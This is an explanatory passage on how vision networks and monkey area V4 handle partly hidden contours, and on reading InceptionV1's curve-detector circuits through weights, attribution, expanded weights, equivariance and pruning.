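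These comparisons are good evidence that training on natural images shapes how the network responds to fragments, but they don't show that the network completes them. A layer with only corner detectors and no means of completion would also produce a positive closure score, because the complete triangle and the aligned corners would activate the same three detectors, while the disordered corners would activate others. The score would probably also rise with longer sides, because the fragments would then contain more of the triangle. The training comparisons don't rule out this explanation either, since a network trained on white noise would lack useful corner detectors. A stricter test would compare the response to the aligned corners with the sum predicted from the responses to each corner alone.

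Baker and colleagues also give examples of photographs that a network misclassifies when the object is partly covered. VGG-19, a convolutional network from 2014, correctly labeled a lion behind thin cage bars with a probability of 0.777. After they added four wider black bars, the probability fell to 0.002 and "lion" dropped to 75th place. The added bars hid other features as well as the outline, including the texture of the fur, so this result doesn't show that the broken outline alone caused the failure.

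### Linking separate pieces

Contour integration is the related ability to pick out a chain of separate elements that lie along one path. Doshi, Konkle and Alvarez (2025), in *A feedforward mechanism for human-like contour integration*, tested it with images of 256 small striped patches, 12 of which formed a path in half of the images. In the other half, the same 12 patches kept their positions but had random orientations, so a network couldn't succeed by detecting that some patches were closer together.

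One study trained a simple classifier on the output of each layer of AlexNet to tell apart the two kinds of image in a contour task, where chance was 50%. With random weights, no layer exceeded 60%. After ordinary training on ImageNet, the best layer reached 68%. Training the whole network further on the contour task raised accuracy to 94.3%, with no feedback connections or connections within layers.

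This is a large gain, so they checked whether the network was using a shortcut. They moved the patches sideways off the path by up to 8 pixels, about half the width of a patch, without changing their orientations. Accuracy fell almost to chance, although neighboring patches were still close together and similarly oriented. The network must therefore have relied on the patches forming a continuous path.

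Doshi and colleagues also built PinholeNets, which have as many layers and filters as AlexNet but much smaller receptive fields. The table shows how well they detected contours after the same further training, using the fifth convolutional layer.

| Network | Receptive field in fifth layer (pixels) | Contour detection |
|---|---|---|
| PinholeNet P11 | 11 | 52.3% |
| PinholeNet P17 | 17 | 57.0% |
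| PinholeNet P31 | 31 | 61.8% |
| PinholeNet P33 | 33 | 70.7% |
| AlexNet | 195 | 88.8% |

The PinholeNets still recognized objects reasonably well, with 46% to 54% accuracy on ImageNet. For a fairer comparison, AlexNet's original training was stopped early, when its accuracy was 50%, and it still reached 89% on contours. Networks can evidently learn to classify many photographs without being able to link distant edges, which may be why ordinary training encourages this ability so little.

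How closely the network's performance matched people's depended on the paths it was trained on. Doshi and colleagues showed 1,000 pairs of images to people and included 78 of them in the analysis. These participants found winding paths harder than gently curving ones. A network trained on paths of every curvature did not share this weakness, and its signal strength correlated only weakly (0.19) with how often people got each pair right. When the researchers trained it only on paths that turn by 20° from one patch to the next, still without using any human answers, the correlation rose to 0.77, close to the maximum of 0.79 that the consistency of the human data allows.

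Newer architectures didn't help without further training. The best layer of ResNet-50 reached about 69%, and a vision transformer, which can compare distant image patches within a single layer, reached 58%.

These results concern detecting alignment, which is slightly different from completion. A network can detect that 12 patches line up without responding to the gaps between them as if they contained a contour. The classifiers also take whole layers as input, so their accuracy doesn't show whether any single unit prefers aligned patches. Doshi and colleagues suggest looking for such units as a next step.

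### Occluded shapes in area V4

Baker et al., Kim et al. and Doshi et al. all measured the behavior of a whole network or layer, even though recording single units in a network is easy. Neuroscientists, by contrast, have often recorded single neurons while monkeys looked at occluded shapes. Many of these recordings come from V4, where neurons respond to curves and corners at particular places on an object's outline.

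In natural scenes, an occluder also creates contours that belong to no single object. When one disc partly covers another, the visible part of the lower disc is a crescent with two sharp points. These points are called accidental because they come from the overlap and not from the shape of the disc. In *Partial Occlusion Modulates Contour-Based Shape Encoding in Primate Area V4*, Bushnell, Harding and colleagues (2011) presented crescents alone and next to a disc that seemed to cover part of them. Neurons that preferred a sharp point responded to it on an isolated crescent, but responded much less when the adjacent disc made the point look like a result of occlusion.

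The most informative control was a small gap between the two shapes, which reversed the suppression. The gap removes the impression that one shape lies behind the other but hardly changes the pointed contour. Other controls made local contrast and the closeness of the shapes unlikely explanations, and Bushnell and colleagues think the neurons depend on the T-junctions where the outlines meet. *Visual Functions of Primate Area V4* (Pasupathy, Popovkina and Kim, 2020) describes a neuron that responded most strongly to a broad curve and kept responding when the second shape was present, because that curve was still a real part of an object.

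Ignoring false corners is a useful step towards recovering the true shape, but it is not completion, because the neurons do not respond to the hidden part of the disc. The hand-built corner unit could do something similar in a simple case, since it gives 0 for a T-junction that contains its corner. But its negative weights would have the same effect on any extra arm, whether or not the arm belonged to an occluder.

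In *The Role of Visual Area V4*, Kosai, El-Shamayleh and colleagues (2014) measured how neurons' responses change as more of a shape is hidden. They trained two macaques to judge whether two successive shapes were the same, with 36 randomly placed dots covering part of the second shape. Larger dots hid more of it. For each of 62 neurons, they chose one shape that evoked a strong response and one that evoked a weak response.

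The neurons always became less selective between the two shapes as occlusion increased, some much faster than others. The 24 neurons whose responses fitted a simple model of curvature retained their selectivity best. Based on spikes counted from 50 to 500 milliseconds after the shape appeared, the median curvature-tuned neuron needed 86% of the area to be free of dots to support 82% correct choices, compared with 94% for the median of the other neurons. Each neuron was tested with dots in a color it did not prefer, so the dots might have suppressed it directly. Kosai and colleagues think this cannot explain the differences, because more than half of the neurons responded more to their nonpreferred shape as the dots grew.

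A decline with occlusion is what adding up fragments predicts, and the decline can be steep. Suppose that occluders hide each piece of the arch unit's arch independently with probability q, and that their own edges have no effect. The average activation is then

1.5(1 − q)³ + 3 · 0.5 · q(1 − q)² = 1.5(1 − q)²

The unit keeps 81% of its average response when 10% of the pieces are hidden, but only 35% when 41% are hidden. So a rapid decline doesn't mean that a neuron handles occlusion in a special way, and a slower decline doesn't by itself demonstrate completion. The curvature-tuned neurons may simply have depended on shorter stretches of contour or had lower thresholds.

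The timing of the responses is harder to explain as a sum of fragments. In *Dynamic representation of partially occluded objects in primate prefrontal and visual cortex*, Fyall, El-Shamayleh and colleagues (2017) reanalyzed the V4 recordings and found that 30 of 85 neurons had two response peaks. The first came about 84 milliseconds after the shape appeared and weakened as occlusion increased. The second came at about 214 milliseconds and tended to be strongest at intermediate levels of occlusion. These neurons also distinguished occluded shapes better during the second peak than the first.

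Neurons in the ventrolateral prefrontal cortex, an area involved in memory and decisions that sends signals back to V4, responded most strongly at about 157 milliseconds, between the two peaks. Of 98 neurons there whose activity depended on occlusion, 71 responded more strongly when the dots hid more of the shape. Their responses were weaker when the dots had the same color as the background, so a visible occluder had a different effect from a blank gap.

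Fyall and colleagues propose that feedback from the prefrontal cortex causes the second peak in V4. In their computer model, removing this feedback also removed the peak. The order of the responses is consistent with this explanation, but they did not block the feedback in the monkeys, and signals from elsewhere could arrive at a similar time. At least one reviewer of *Dynamic representation of partially occluded objects in primate prefrontal and visual cortex* was not convinced that neurons with one peak and neurons with two are distinct groups. Fyall and colleagues later reported similar results using a separate, model-based way of identifying the neurons.

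Illusory figures provide more direct evidence of completion in V4. Vanderbilt University (2013) describes recordings in which groups of V4 neurons fired for a pattern that produces an illusory shape but not for an almost identical pattern that doesn't. *Equivalent Representation of Real and Illusory Contours in Macaque V4* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2012) found that V4 represents the two kinds of contour in equivalent ways. It also cites earlier recordings of cells in the primary visual cortex and V2 that signal illusory contours. According to Pasupathy and colleagues, damage to V4 impairs monkeys' perception of illusory contours, which suggests that V4 activity contributes to perception.

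### Does completion need recurrence?

A recurrent network has connections within a layer or from later layers back to earlier ones, so its activity can change while the image stays the same. The cortex has many such connections but InceptionV1 has none, so it is unclear whether InceptionV1 can complete a contour.

People take time to complete a partly hidden object, which is one reason to think that completion needs recurrence. Guttman, Sekuler and Kellman (2003) found that completion takes longer when more of the object is hidden, whereas a feedforward network performs the same number of steps for every image. However, responses could also be slow after a single feedforward pass if people need longer to decide when the evidence is weak.

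In predictive coding models, later layers send back predictions of the activity in earlier layers, and the network adjusts its activity to reduce the prediction errors. *Predictive coding feedback results in perceived illusory contours* (2021) reports that this feedback makes a network respond to illusory contours, and reviews evidence that feedforward networks rely more on local detail than people do. *Sparse Deep Predictive Coding captures contour integration capabilities* (2019) reports that feedback strengthens smoothly continuing contours and helps the model interpret noisy images. These studies show that feedback can help, but they don't show that it is necessary.

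Doshi and colleagues, however, showed that a purely feedforward network can link separate elements much as people do. They also reproduced "uncrowding". People find it harder to judge a small offset between two lines when a shape surrounds them, but adding more copies of the shape makes the task easier again. VGG-19 showed the same pattern after further training on a version of the task in which the lines and shapes did not overlap. The result was fragile, since only about two of the seven networks that trained successfully showed it clearly, and AlexNet never learned the task. Still, even a few successes refute other researchers' claim that no feedforward network can produce uncrowding.

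*Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025) also treats architecture as less important, and attributes human-like performance to large amounts of training data and a bias towards integrating contours.

Completing contours does not strictly require recurrence, because any recurrent network that runs for a fixed number of steps computes the same function as a deeper feedforward network whose layers share weights. It is still unclear whether ordinary feedforward networks learn to complete contours, and how the brain does it. Doshi and colleagues suggest that connections within early areas strengthen edges that line up with their neighbors, and that later areas combine these edges into whole contours. The evidence from V4 would fit this view if feedback also helps when much of a shape is hidden, but most of that evidence comes from simple shapes and random dots. Guo, Ainsworth and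 colleagues (2025), in *Macaque spatiotemporal neural dynamics during perception of object-object occlusion images*, have begun recording responses to objects that cover one another, and say the mechanisms are not fully understood.

The two sides also disagree partly because they expect completion in different places. If completion means activity at the location of the gap in an early layer, a feedforward network can't achieve it across a gap wider than that layer's receptive fields, but feedback could carry the information there from a later layer. If it means that a later unit responds to the whole contour despite the gap, a feedforward network has no such limit. A mixed3b curve detector could complete a contour only in this second sense. Its response to a broken arc would have to exceed the sum predicted from the fragments, and the behavior of the smaller units in conv2d2 suggests that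 it would not.

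## Reading the wiring from the weights

Drawn arcs and photographs show how strongly a curve detector responds, but the weights are needed to see how the network computes that response. Most of the curve detectors in mixed3b belong to the branch with 5×5 filters, which takes its input from mixed3a. Their main inputs from that layer are line detectors and smaller, less precise curve detectors called "early curve" units.

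### One slice at a time

mixed3a has 256 units and a 5×5 filter covers 25 positions, so a single curve detector has 6,400 weights. It helps to divide them by input unit, which gives 256 slices of 25 weights each. The center cell of a slice holds the weight for the input unit's activity at the curve detector's own position, the cell above it holds the weight for activity one position higher, and so on.

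A slice is hard to interpret without knowing what its input unit responds to. The first layer is the exception, because its weights apply directly to red, green and blue and look like small pictures. Olah, in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* (2020), therefore describes understanding the units first, then the weights that connect them. By then the Circuits researchers understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 units quite well, with about 80% coverage in the early layers.

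The researchers usually start with the largest slices, measured by the square root of the sum of the squared weights, and label each one with a visualization of its input unit. This leaves many small weights unexamined. Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) write in *Visualizing Weights* that they don't know how much of a unit's behavior depends on these weights.

The next table shows an invented slice of weights from an early curve unit for arches to a larger curve detector for arches.

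| | 2 left | 1 left | Center | 1 right | 2 right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 up | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| 1 up | −1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | −1 |
| Center | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 down | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 down | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose an arch runs through the five positive cells and gives the early unit an activation of 1 in each. The slice then adds 2 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 2 = 11 to the curve detector's pre-activation. The same arch adds 0 if it is one position lower and −5 if it is one position higher. So the weights specify both the shape and its position.

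### Excitation along the arc

The learned slices follow this plan. Olah and colleagues found that whenever an early curve unit and a mixed3b curve detector have similar orientations, the slice between them contains an arc of strong positive weights surrounded by small negative or zero weights. They describe the later unit as detecting a "tangent curve" at each point, a smaller curve that runs along the larger one.

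The invented slice exaggerates the bend. Neighboring positions in mixed3a are 8 pixels apart in the image, so a slice spans 32 pixels between the centers of its outermost cells. Over that distance, an arc with a radius of 60 pixels departs from a straight line by about 2 pixels, a quarter of the distance between positions, but its direction changes more noticeably, by 31°. A single slice therefore shows curvature only coarsely, and comparing slices for input units at different orientations should reveal more.

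Olah and colleagues found that when an early unit's orientation is slightly off, its positive weights are often larger on the side of the arc where it fits better. For an arch, an early unit turned slightly clockwise matches the right side, where the contour slopes downward, and one turned counterclockwise matches the left.

### Inhibition from the opposite curve

Early curve units with the opposite orientation have negative weights along the arc. This may explain why echoes (weak responses to the opposite arc) disappear between mixed3a and mixed3b.

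Suppose an early arch unit gives 1 for an arch and 0.2 for a cup, and an early cup unit does the reverse. A later unit that receives only the arch unit's output, with a weight of +1, still gives 0.2 for a cup. If it also receives the cup unit's output with a weight of −1, it gets 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 for an arch and 0.2 − 1 = −0.8 for a cup, and the ReLU turns the −0.8 into 0.

The same result holds for the tuning curve written as a sum of three waves. Subtracting the response of the opposite unit gives

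r(θ) − r(θ + 180°) = 2a₁ cos θ + 2a₃ cos 3θ

The second wave, which produces the echo, cancels out. In the real network, the cancellation depends on how closely the positive and negative weights match.

### What the line detectors contribute

Olah and colleagues name line detectors as the other main input, but give no figure for their share. According to Rohin Shah's summary of *Curve Circuits* in the Alignment Newsletter, Gabor filters form "proto-lines", which form lines and early curves, which form the curve detectors. At each step, the weights from units for the smaller shape are positive where that shape runs along the larger one.

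Line detectors should be better at showing where a contour runs than which way it bends. The contour is horizontal at the top of an arch and at the bottom of a cup, so the same line unit responds to both. At the ends of a slice, the 60-pixel arch and cup tilt in opposite directions by about 15° each, and broadly tuned line units would respond almost equally to both. Early curve units can supply the direction of the bend. Input from line detectors would also explain why the curve detectors respond somewhat to straight edges.

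### Multiplying out the bottleneck

The network does not store the 5×5 slices between mixed3a and mixed3b, because the 5×5 filters read the 32 grids that the 1×1 convolution produces, not the 256 of mixed3a itself. *Visualizing Weights* notes that units in such a bottleneck are often polysemantic, because so much information has to fit into so few of them. Researchers therefore usually skip them by multiplying the two sets of weights together:

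W_i(d) = Σ_k U_k(d) · V_ki

V_ki is the 1×1 weight from mixed3a unit i to bottleneck unit k, U_k(d) is the curve detector's weight for bottleneck unit k at offset d, and W_i(d) is the cell at offset d in the multiplied-out slice for unit i.

Each curve detector has only 800 weights of its own (32 × 25). The other 8,192 weights (256 × 32) belong to the bottleneck, which the detector shares with the 95 other units in the branch. At every position, the detector's 256 multiplied-out weights are a mixture of the same 32 patterns. Some of the small weights in the long tail might therefore be side effects of sharing the bottleneck and play no role in detecting curves.

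Multiplying the weights also ignores the ReLU between the bottleneck and the 5×5 filters. Suppose one bottleneck unit has a weight of +1 for early arches and −1 for early cups, and the curve detector has a weight of +1 for that unit. The multiplied weights are then +1 for arches and −1 for cups. An arch does add 1 to the curve detector's input, but a cup alone doesn't subtract 1, because the ReLU turns the bottleneck unit's sum of −1 into 0. The cup can cancel an arch at the same position but can't push the curve detector below its resting level.

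A second bottleneck unit could produce real inhibition if it had a positive weight for cups and the curve detector had a negative weight for that unit. Both arrangements can produce the same multiplied-out slice, so the slice alone can't distinguish them. In the photographs, arcs more than 45° from unit 379's preferred orientation gave the most negative pre-activations. Those measurements came from the intact network with every ReLU in place, so the inhibition of unit 379 is real, although its exact size may differ from the multiplied-out weights.

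The Circuits researchers use a different shortcut for the branch that pools before its 1×1 filters. They copy each weight across the whole pooling region, which shows where an input could affect the output but not that pooling keeps only the largest value in the region.

### Attribution on a single image

Weights show what could excite a unit. To find out what did excite it on a particular image, researchers multiply each weight by the activation it applies to:

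contribution of unit i at offset d = w_i(d) · a_i(p + d)

Within one layer, these contributions and the bias add up exactly to the pre-activation. Setting only one input to zero therefore subtracts that input's contribution from the pre-activation.

The hand-built arch unit shows why this is useful. On a straight horizontal line, its side inputs cancel out, so the pre-activation is the same as if they were inactive. Attribution shows that they are active, contributing +0.4 and −0.4 on each side.

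However, an inactive input has zero attribution. An arch excites the arch unit partly because no cup is present to inhibit it, but attribution doesn't measure the effect of the cup's absence.

For the mixed3b curve detectors, attribution is exact only with respect to the 32 bottleneck units. The Circuits researchers describe the pre-activation as a linear function of mixed3a, which leaves out the ReLU in between. One can restore exactness for a given image by including only the bottleneck units that are active on it:

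w_i(p, d) = Σ_(k active at p + d) U_k(d) · V_ki

The weights then differ between images and positions, and the biases of the active bottleneck units also contribute to the sum. In the example with a single bottleneck unit, a cup turns the unit off, so the cup's weight becomes 0 and so does its contribution, which is correct.

A table of 6,400 contributions is hard to read, so the researchers turned it into a picture by optimizing an image to activate the mixed3a units in proportion to their contributions, each at its own position. They made these pictures gray and partly transparent to lay them over the photographs. With these overlays, they found faint arcs in many of the photographs that activated unit 379 but that Cammarata had labelled "unrelated".

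The pictures use the absolute values of the contributions to show what inhibited the unit as well as what excited it, so an arc in the picture may have reduced the unit's response. This is another reason to be careful with the claim that the unit detects curves that people miss. Separate pictures for positive and negative contributions would show whether the faint arcs raised the activation, and adding up the positive contributions along each arc would show by how much.

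### Following a path through several layers

A mixed3a unit is itself built from conv2d2 units, so one can ask what a curve detector responds to two layers back. *Visualizing Weights* describes "expanded weights", which come from multiplying the weights along every path between two units and adding up the results:

W_AC(d) = Σ_B Σ_e W_BC(e) · W_AB(d − e)

A is the early unit, C is the late one, and B stands for each unit in between. The offset d from C to A consists of two steps, e from C to B and d − e from B to A. Two 5×5 slices combine into a 9×9 one if no layer skips positions. In practice, researchers replace every non-linear step with the closest linear one and have the software calculate the gradient of C with respect to A, as it does during training, instead of writing out the sum over B. This doesn't require knowing how the model stores its weights.

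Expanded weights sometimes reveal a simpler structure than single-layer weights do. Unit 208 in mixed3b, which responds to a black-and-white center, combines many mixed3a units that compare color with its absence. The expanded weights from conv2d2 show that, together, these connections detect a lack of color in the middle.

They can also hide a strong connection. Unit 345 in mixed3b detects boundaries where fine texture meets coarse texture, whichever side the fine texture is on. In simplified form, let L and R be the amounts of fine texture on the left and right:

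D₁ = ReLU(L − R)
D₂ = ReLU(R − L)
boundary = D₁ + D₂ = |L − R|

Without the ReLUs, L has weights of +1 through D₁ and −1 through D₂, which sum to zero. The unit depends strongly on fine texture, but the expanded weights make it look as though texture has no effect.

Expanding a curve detector's weights back to the pixels runs into the same problem. Without the ReLU, the opposite-sign filter pairs behind complex Gabor units cancel, which would hide much of the detector's sensitivity to edges. It is safer to stop at conv2d1, where the complex Gabor units are. Expanded weights from mixed3b to conv2d1 typically have smooth shapes that resemble drawings of electron orbitals. Voss and colleagues aren't sure how to interpret them.

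They mention three remedies for cancellation, but don't develop them. One can find the largest gradient that any input could produce between the two units, calculate the gradient on a particular image, or collect gradients from many images and sort them into typical cases.

Combining input units also makes the weights more manageable. Non-negative matrix factorization approximates a large table of numbers as a sum of a few patterns without negative values. Factorizing the weights of six units that detect a change from fine to coarse texture gave two main groups of conv2d2 inputs, one for fine texture and one for coarse. But on a boundary detector like unit 345, the basic version puts units for both directions of change into one group, which makes the result hard to interpret.

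Polysemantic units make all these methods harder. If a unit with five meanings connects to another with five, a single slice may combine 25 relationships. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) describes tracing connections between learned features instead. The method is to remove a feature's activity, find the activity in the next layer that changes most, and match it to a feature there. This measures an effect in the running network, so it includes the ReLUs that expanded weights leave out. In one example, the features were mostly in the 5×5 branches of successive layers, and those in mixed4b responded to animals facing left or right.

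### Weights that rotate with their units

Ten curve detectors with 256 slices each would be a lot to read if every detector worked differently. They mostly don't. If the input unit and the output unit both turn by the same angle, the slice between them turns too:

W(Ri → Ro, Rd) = W(i → o, d)

R is a rotation, Ri and Ro are the rotated versions of input unit i and output unit o, and Rd is the rotated offset. A quarter turn clockwise moves the band of positive weights across the top of the invented slice to the right side, where it connects early and late units for arcs that bulge to the right.

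Olah and colleagues show this with four curve detectors at 90° intervals and the four matching early curve units. Of the 16 slices, the four that connect units with the same orientation excite the later unit, and the other 12 inhibit it. If the symmetry were exact, there would be only four distinct slices, one for each angle between input and output. Mirror symmetry would reduce these to three, because a quarter turn left is the mirror image of a quarter turn right.

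The researchers chose these four because they had clean weights and even spacing, so other detectors may match less well. A square grid maps onto itself only when rotated by a multiple of 90°, so at other angles the network has to spread the rotated pattern over neighboring cells. Families can have gaps, and a single unit may have an extra connection that its relatives lack. Someone who reads one detector and assumes the rest are identical would miss that connection.

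Even so, Shah estimates that the curve circuit has about 50,000 parameters and that equivariance reduces the amount to understand by a factor of about 50. *Structuring Sparsity* treats the separate detectors as readings of one continuous representation of orientation. If so, their rotated slices would be samples of a pattern that varies smoothly with angle.

Curves are the complicated case because both layers have an orientation. Other circuits need fewer comparisons:

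- Units that detect a change from fine to coarse texture take input from texture units with no particular orientation. Only the output rotates, and the weights rotate with it.
- Units for a green center with a purple surround, or the reverse, combine color-contrast units of every orientation. Here only the inputs rotate, and the orientation disappears from the output.
- Units for colored centers connect to later ones by hue. Similar hues excite. In early layers, very different hues inhibit, while in later layers the inhibition comes mainly from hues that are close but not the same.

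Olah and colleagues think the shift happens because later layers have already separated very different hues. If curves followed the same rule, inhibition would move toward nearby orientations in later layers, but the four detectors are too far apart to show this.

As a further check, Olah and colleagues trained a network loosely based on InceptionV1 in which half the units had to come in 16 rotated copies and the other half had to be unaffected by rotation. Its accuracy was very poor because they did not tune it, but the layer corresponding to mixed3b still learned families of curve, boundary and fur detectors like those in the original network. Although the design required rotated copies, it did not require the copied shape to be a curve.

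### From curves to circles and evolutes

Another way to check what the curve detectors detect is to look at which units use their output. Olah and colleagues found that the next layer uses them mainly to detect complex shapes and three-dimensional curvature, including circles and spirals. Unit 379 would be of little use for detecting spirals if it mainly detected clock faces.

A circle unit has positive weights for a different curve on each side of its center. Reversing all of these curves produces a unit for an "evolute", the Circuits researchers' name for a shape whose curves face away from the middle. (In geometry, the word means something else.)

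| Position | Curve that excites a circle unit | Curve that excites an evolute unit |
|---|---|---|
| Above the center | Bulges up | Bulges down |
| Right of the center | Bulges right | Bulges left |
| Below the center | Bulges down | Bulges up |
| Left of the center | Bulges left | Bulges right |

Both units use the same four kinds of curve, so a list of their strongest inputs would look identical. The units differ only in the positions of the weights within the slices. With a weight of +1 for each curve in the table and a bias of −3, a complete circle gives the circle unit 4 − 3 = 1. The same four arcs in the evolute arrangement give it −3, because none falls where the unit has a positive weight for it.

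Rotating a circle by 90° swaps the four arcs but leaves their sum unchanged. A family of detectors tuned to different orientations can therefore feed a unit whose response doesn't depend on orientation, as long as the weights rotate with the inputs. Evolutes, like circles, appear at more than one size. Medium curves from mixed3a form medium evolutes in mixed3b, and large curves from mixed3b form both large circles and large evolutes in mixed4a.

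Other arrangements of curves give other shapes. For example, an arch followed by a cup makes an S lying on its side. mixed3b already has units for S-shapes, spirals and "divots", which are sharp bumps that stick out of a contour. These units take input from the early curve detectors in mixed3a.

*Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) reached a similar conclusion about a circle detector by removing weights. The method searches for a small set of weights that preserves a unit's response to chosen images, rather than starting from the largest slices. Arcs at different rotations depended on separate sets of weights, while arcs of different sizes at the same rotation shared one set. The table predicts the first result. The second suggests that the detector doesn't need a separate mechanism for each size of circle, which would make sense if its inputs already respond to a range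 of radii, as the mixed3b curve detectors do.

### Where combing might come from

Combing, the curve detectors' slight preference for lines perpendicular to the arc, is harder to explain from the weights, but the weights help in assessing the proposed causes.

Wheels and clocks don't fully explain combing. Their spokes and minute marks are mostly inside the rim, but curve detectors respond to perpendicular lines on both sides of the arc. Line detectors also show combing, and a straight line has no inside. Eyelashes, which point outward from a curve, and ruler marks, which meet a straight edge, could help explain these cases.

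If combing exists to help detect fur, later fur units should have large positive weights for curve detectors. The weights known so far don't support this. The oriented fur detectors in mixed3b, which respond to fur that parts like hair on a head, combine simpler fur units from mixed3a that converge in a particular way. Fur units in later layers could still have large positive weights for curve detectors.

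If perpendicular lines help by making an arc stand out, the network should favor them next to the arc and disfavor parallel ones. It should also do this if combing is a by-product of a shortcut in building the detectors, but for a different reason.

A line or curve detector has to distinguish a contour from a repeating texture such as stripes, and the network seems to do this with weak inhibition from lines parallel to the contour. Direct inhibition has no limit, so very strong parallel lines could silence the detector even when the contour is real, as with the inner and outer edges of a wheel rim. An indirect connection can limit the effect. Take an edge unit Q in conv2d1 that is perpendicular to the contour. Lines parallel to the contour inhibit it:

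Q = ReLU(0.4 + perpendicular lines − parallel lines)

The numbers are invented, and 0.4 stands for whatever keeps Q slightly active on an ordinary background. Suppose the contour detector's weight on Q is +0.5.

| Surroundings | Contribution through Q | Contribution from direct inhibition (weight −0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.2 | 0 |
| Parallel lines, strength 1 | 0 | −0.2 |
| Parallel lines, strength 3 | 0 | −0.6 |
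| Perpendicular lines, strength 1 | 0.7 | 0 |

Parallel lines, however strong, can lower the total by at most 0.2 through Q. This limit doesn't require a dedicated unit in the previous layer, but perpendicular lines now excite the detector, an effect called combing.

The shortcut would explain why combing appears in line detectors and in nearly every shape built from them, but so would any other cause that affected the line detectors, since its effects would also spread to later units. There is also weak evidence of combing in the brain. When researchers optimized images for a neuron in area V4 of a macaque, one of the most effective was a circle with lines sticking outward. If combing were common in V4, a cause in natural images would be more plausible, though a brain and a network could also develop the same shortcut.

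Changing the weights could distinguish between some of these explanations. The Circuits researchers think they could remove combing by editing the circuit. If combing is a by-product of limited inhibition, removing the positive weights for perpendicular edges should also change how the detectors respond to arcs among parallel stripes. If combing instead reflects spokes and clock marks, that response should stay about the same.

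## Testing the explanation by cutting and rebuilding the circuit

The positive weights between early curve units and curve detectors form arcs that suggest how the network detects curves, but these weights may not account for most of a detector's response. A curve detector in mixed3b has 6,400 multiplied-out weights, and the Circuits researchers start with the largest slices. Suppose 400 of the weights have a size of 0.1 and form a clear arc, while the other 6,000 have a size of 0.01 and form no visible pattern. If every input is 1 and all the weights are positive, the clear weights contribute 40 and the faint ones 60. If the faint weights instead have random signs, their contributions mostly cancel and typically total less than 1. The largest slices look the same in both cases, so examining them doesn't reveal how much the faint weights contribute.

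The Circuits researchers explained a car detector in InceptionV1 with three slices, which place windows, wheels and car bodies in the right arrangement. In *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs*, Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez ask what justifies leaving out the other connections, and how much of the unit's response would survive without them. Answering these questions requires changing the network and comparing the result with what the explanation predicts.

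### Removing inputs and editing weights

The simplest intervention is to remove one input to a unit and measure its response again. If that input feeds directly into the unit, attribution already gives the outcome. The experiment tests the explanation only if someone predicts the outcome in terms of shapes.

If early cup units suppress the echo in an arch detector, which is a weak response to cups, removing those units should bring the echo back. If no echo appeared in the real network, either the "cup units" would respond to something else or other inputs would also suppress the echo.

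The result also depends on how an input is removed. The edge unit Q from the discussion of combing has an activation of 0.4 on a plain background, which adds 0.2 to a contour detector's input. Setting Q to zero removes that 0.2 everywhere, like a more negative bias, so the detector might fail to respond to faint contours for reasons unrelated to combing. Holding Q at 0.4 keeps the detector's response to a plain background unchanged and removes only the effect of the surrounding lines.

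We can make stronger predictions by editing weights. If we swap the weights for the 45° and 135° inputs of the hand-built arch unit, it outputs 1.5 for a cup and −2.5 for an arch, so it has become a cup detector. To make the same edit to a learned arch detector, we would rotate each large slice by 180° and connect it to the early curve unit with the opposite orientation.

If the small weights are left unchanged, this edit would also test whether they contribute to the detector's tuning. If the large slices explain the tuning, the whole tuning curve should move by 180°. Any response remaining at the old orientation would have to come from the small weights, which nobody had examined.

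### Pruning a circuit

Hamblin and colleagues removed connections from every layer between the pixels and a target unit. They deleted whole slices, which they call kernels, and did not retrain the network afterwards, so whatever remained was already there. Trying every combination of kernels would take far too long, so they gave each kernel a score:

score = average over positions p of |a(p) · ∂f/∂a(p)|

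Here a(p) is what the kernel adds to its output unit at position p, and f is the target's response. The gradient ∂f/∂a(p) measures how strongly the target depends on that addition. Their product estimates how much f would change if the addition were zero:

f(a = 0) ≈ f(a) − a · ∂f/∂a

They added up each kernel's scores over many images and kept the kernels with the highest totals.

The choice of images determines what the pruned circuit preserves. On an arch, the three positive inputs of the hand-built arch unit each score 1, while the two negative inputs score 0 because no cup activates them. Pruning based on arches alone would therefore remove the inhibition, and the unit would then respond to straight lines as well. For their general circuits, Hamblin and colleagues used 2,000 random ImageNet photographs, two per class, so that inhibitory connections can also receive nonzero scores.

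In one study, researchers first pruned circuits for 60 randomly chosen units in each of several networks, including AlexNet and InceptionV1. Three gradient-based scores for ranking kernels performed about equally well, and all three beat a score based on weight size. One of the three was recalculated over ten rounds of pruning, since a kernel's importance can change once others are removed, but this brought no clear advantage. The poor result for weight size suggests that inspecting the slices with the largest weights first can mislead, because a large weight has little effect if its input is rarely active or its output hardly reaches the target unit.

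The next test covered all 896 units in the last three convolutional layers of AlexNet. One version of the network had been trained further with a penalty that pushed whole kernels towards zero, which lowered its ImageNet accuracy from 56.6% to 53.0%. In that version, keeping half of the kernels leading to a unit always kept the correlation with its original activations above 0.99. With fewer kernels, the results varied more from unit to unit. Some units kept their responses with only 0.1% of their kernels, but at that level about 81% of the circuits had no unbroken path from the image to the target unit.

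Pruning cut the circuit for unit 56 in the third layer from 12,864 kernels to 13, few enough for one diagram, and the unit's activations still correlated closely with the originals. Its feature visualization looks complicated, but the strongest path in the diagram detects a magenta dot to the right of the center.

A high correlation shows that someone could recover the original responses by rescaling the circuit's output, but not that the rest of the network would work normally with the pruned unit. If pruning lowered every pre-activation by the same large amount, the correlation would still be perfect, yet the unit might never fire after the ReLU. Hamblin and colleagues also ignored the sign of the correlation, so a circuit that reversed every response would count as a success.

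### What pruning found in the early layers

Hamblin and colleagues left out target units in the first two convolutional layers, so we can learn little from their study about how far an edge or line detector can be pruned. The study does show how later units use those layers. When the researchers kept 10% of the kernels for each of 20 units, the circuits retained almost every first-layer kernel.

This could mean that most later units need nearly all the edge and color filters, or that scores are generally higher in the first layer. To check, the researchers rescaled the scores so that every layer had the same range. The circuits then kept only 35% to 60% of the first-layer kernels, and the unit's responses were preserved better in some cases and worse in others. It therefore remains uncertain how much of the first layer a later unit needs.

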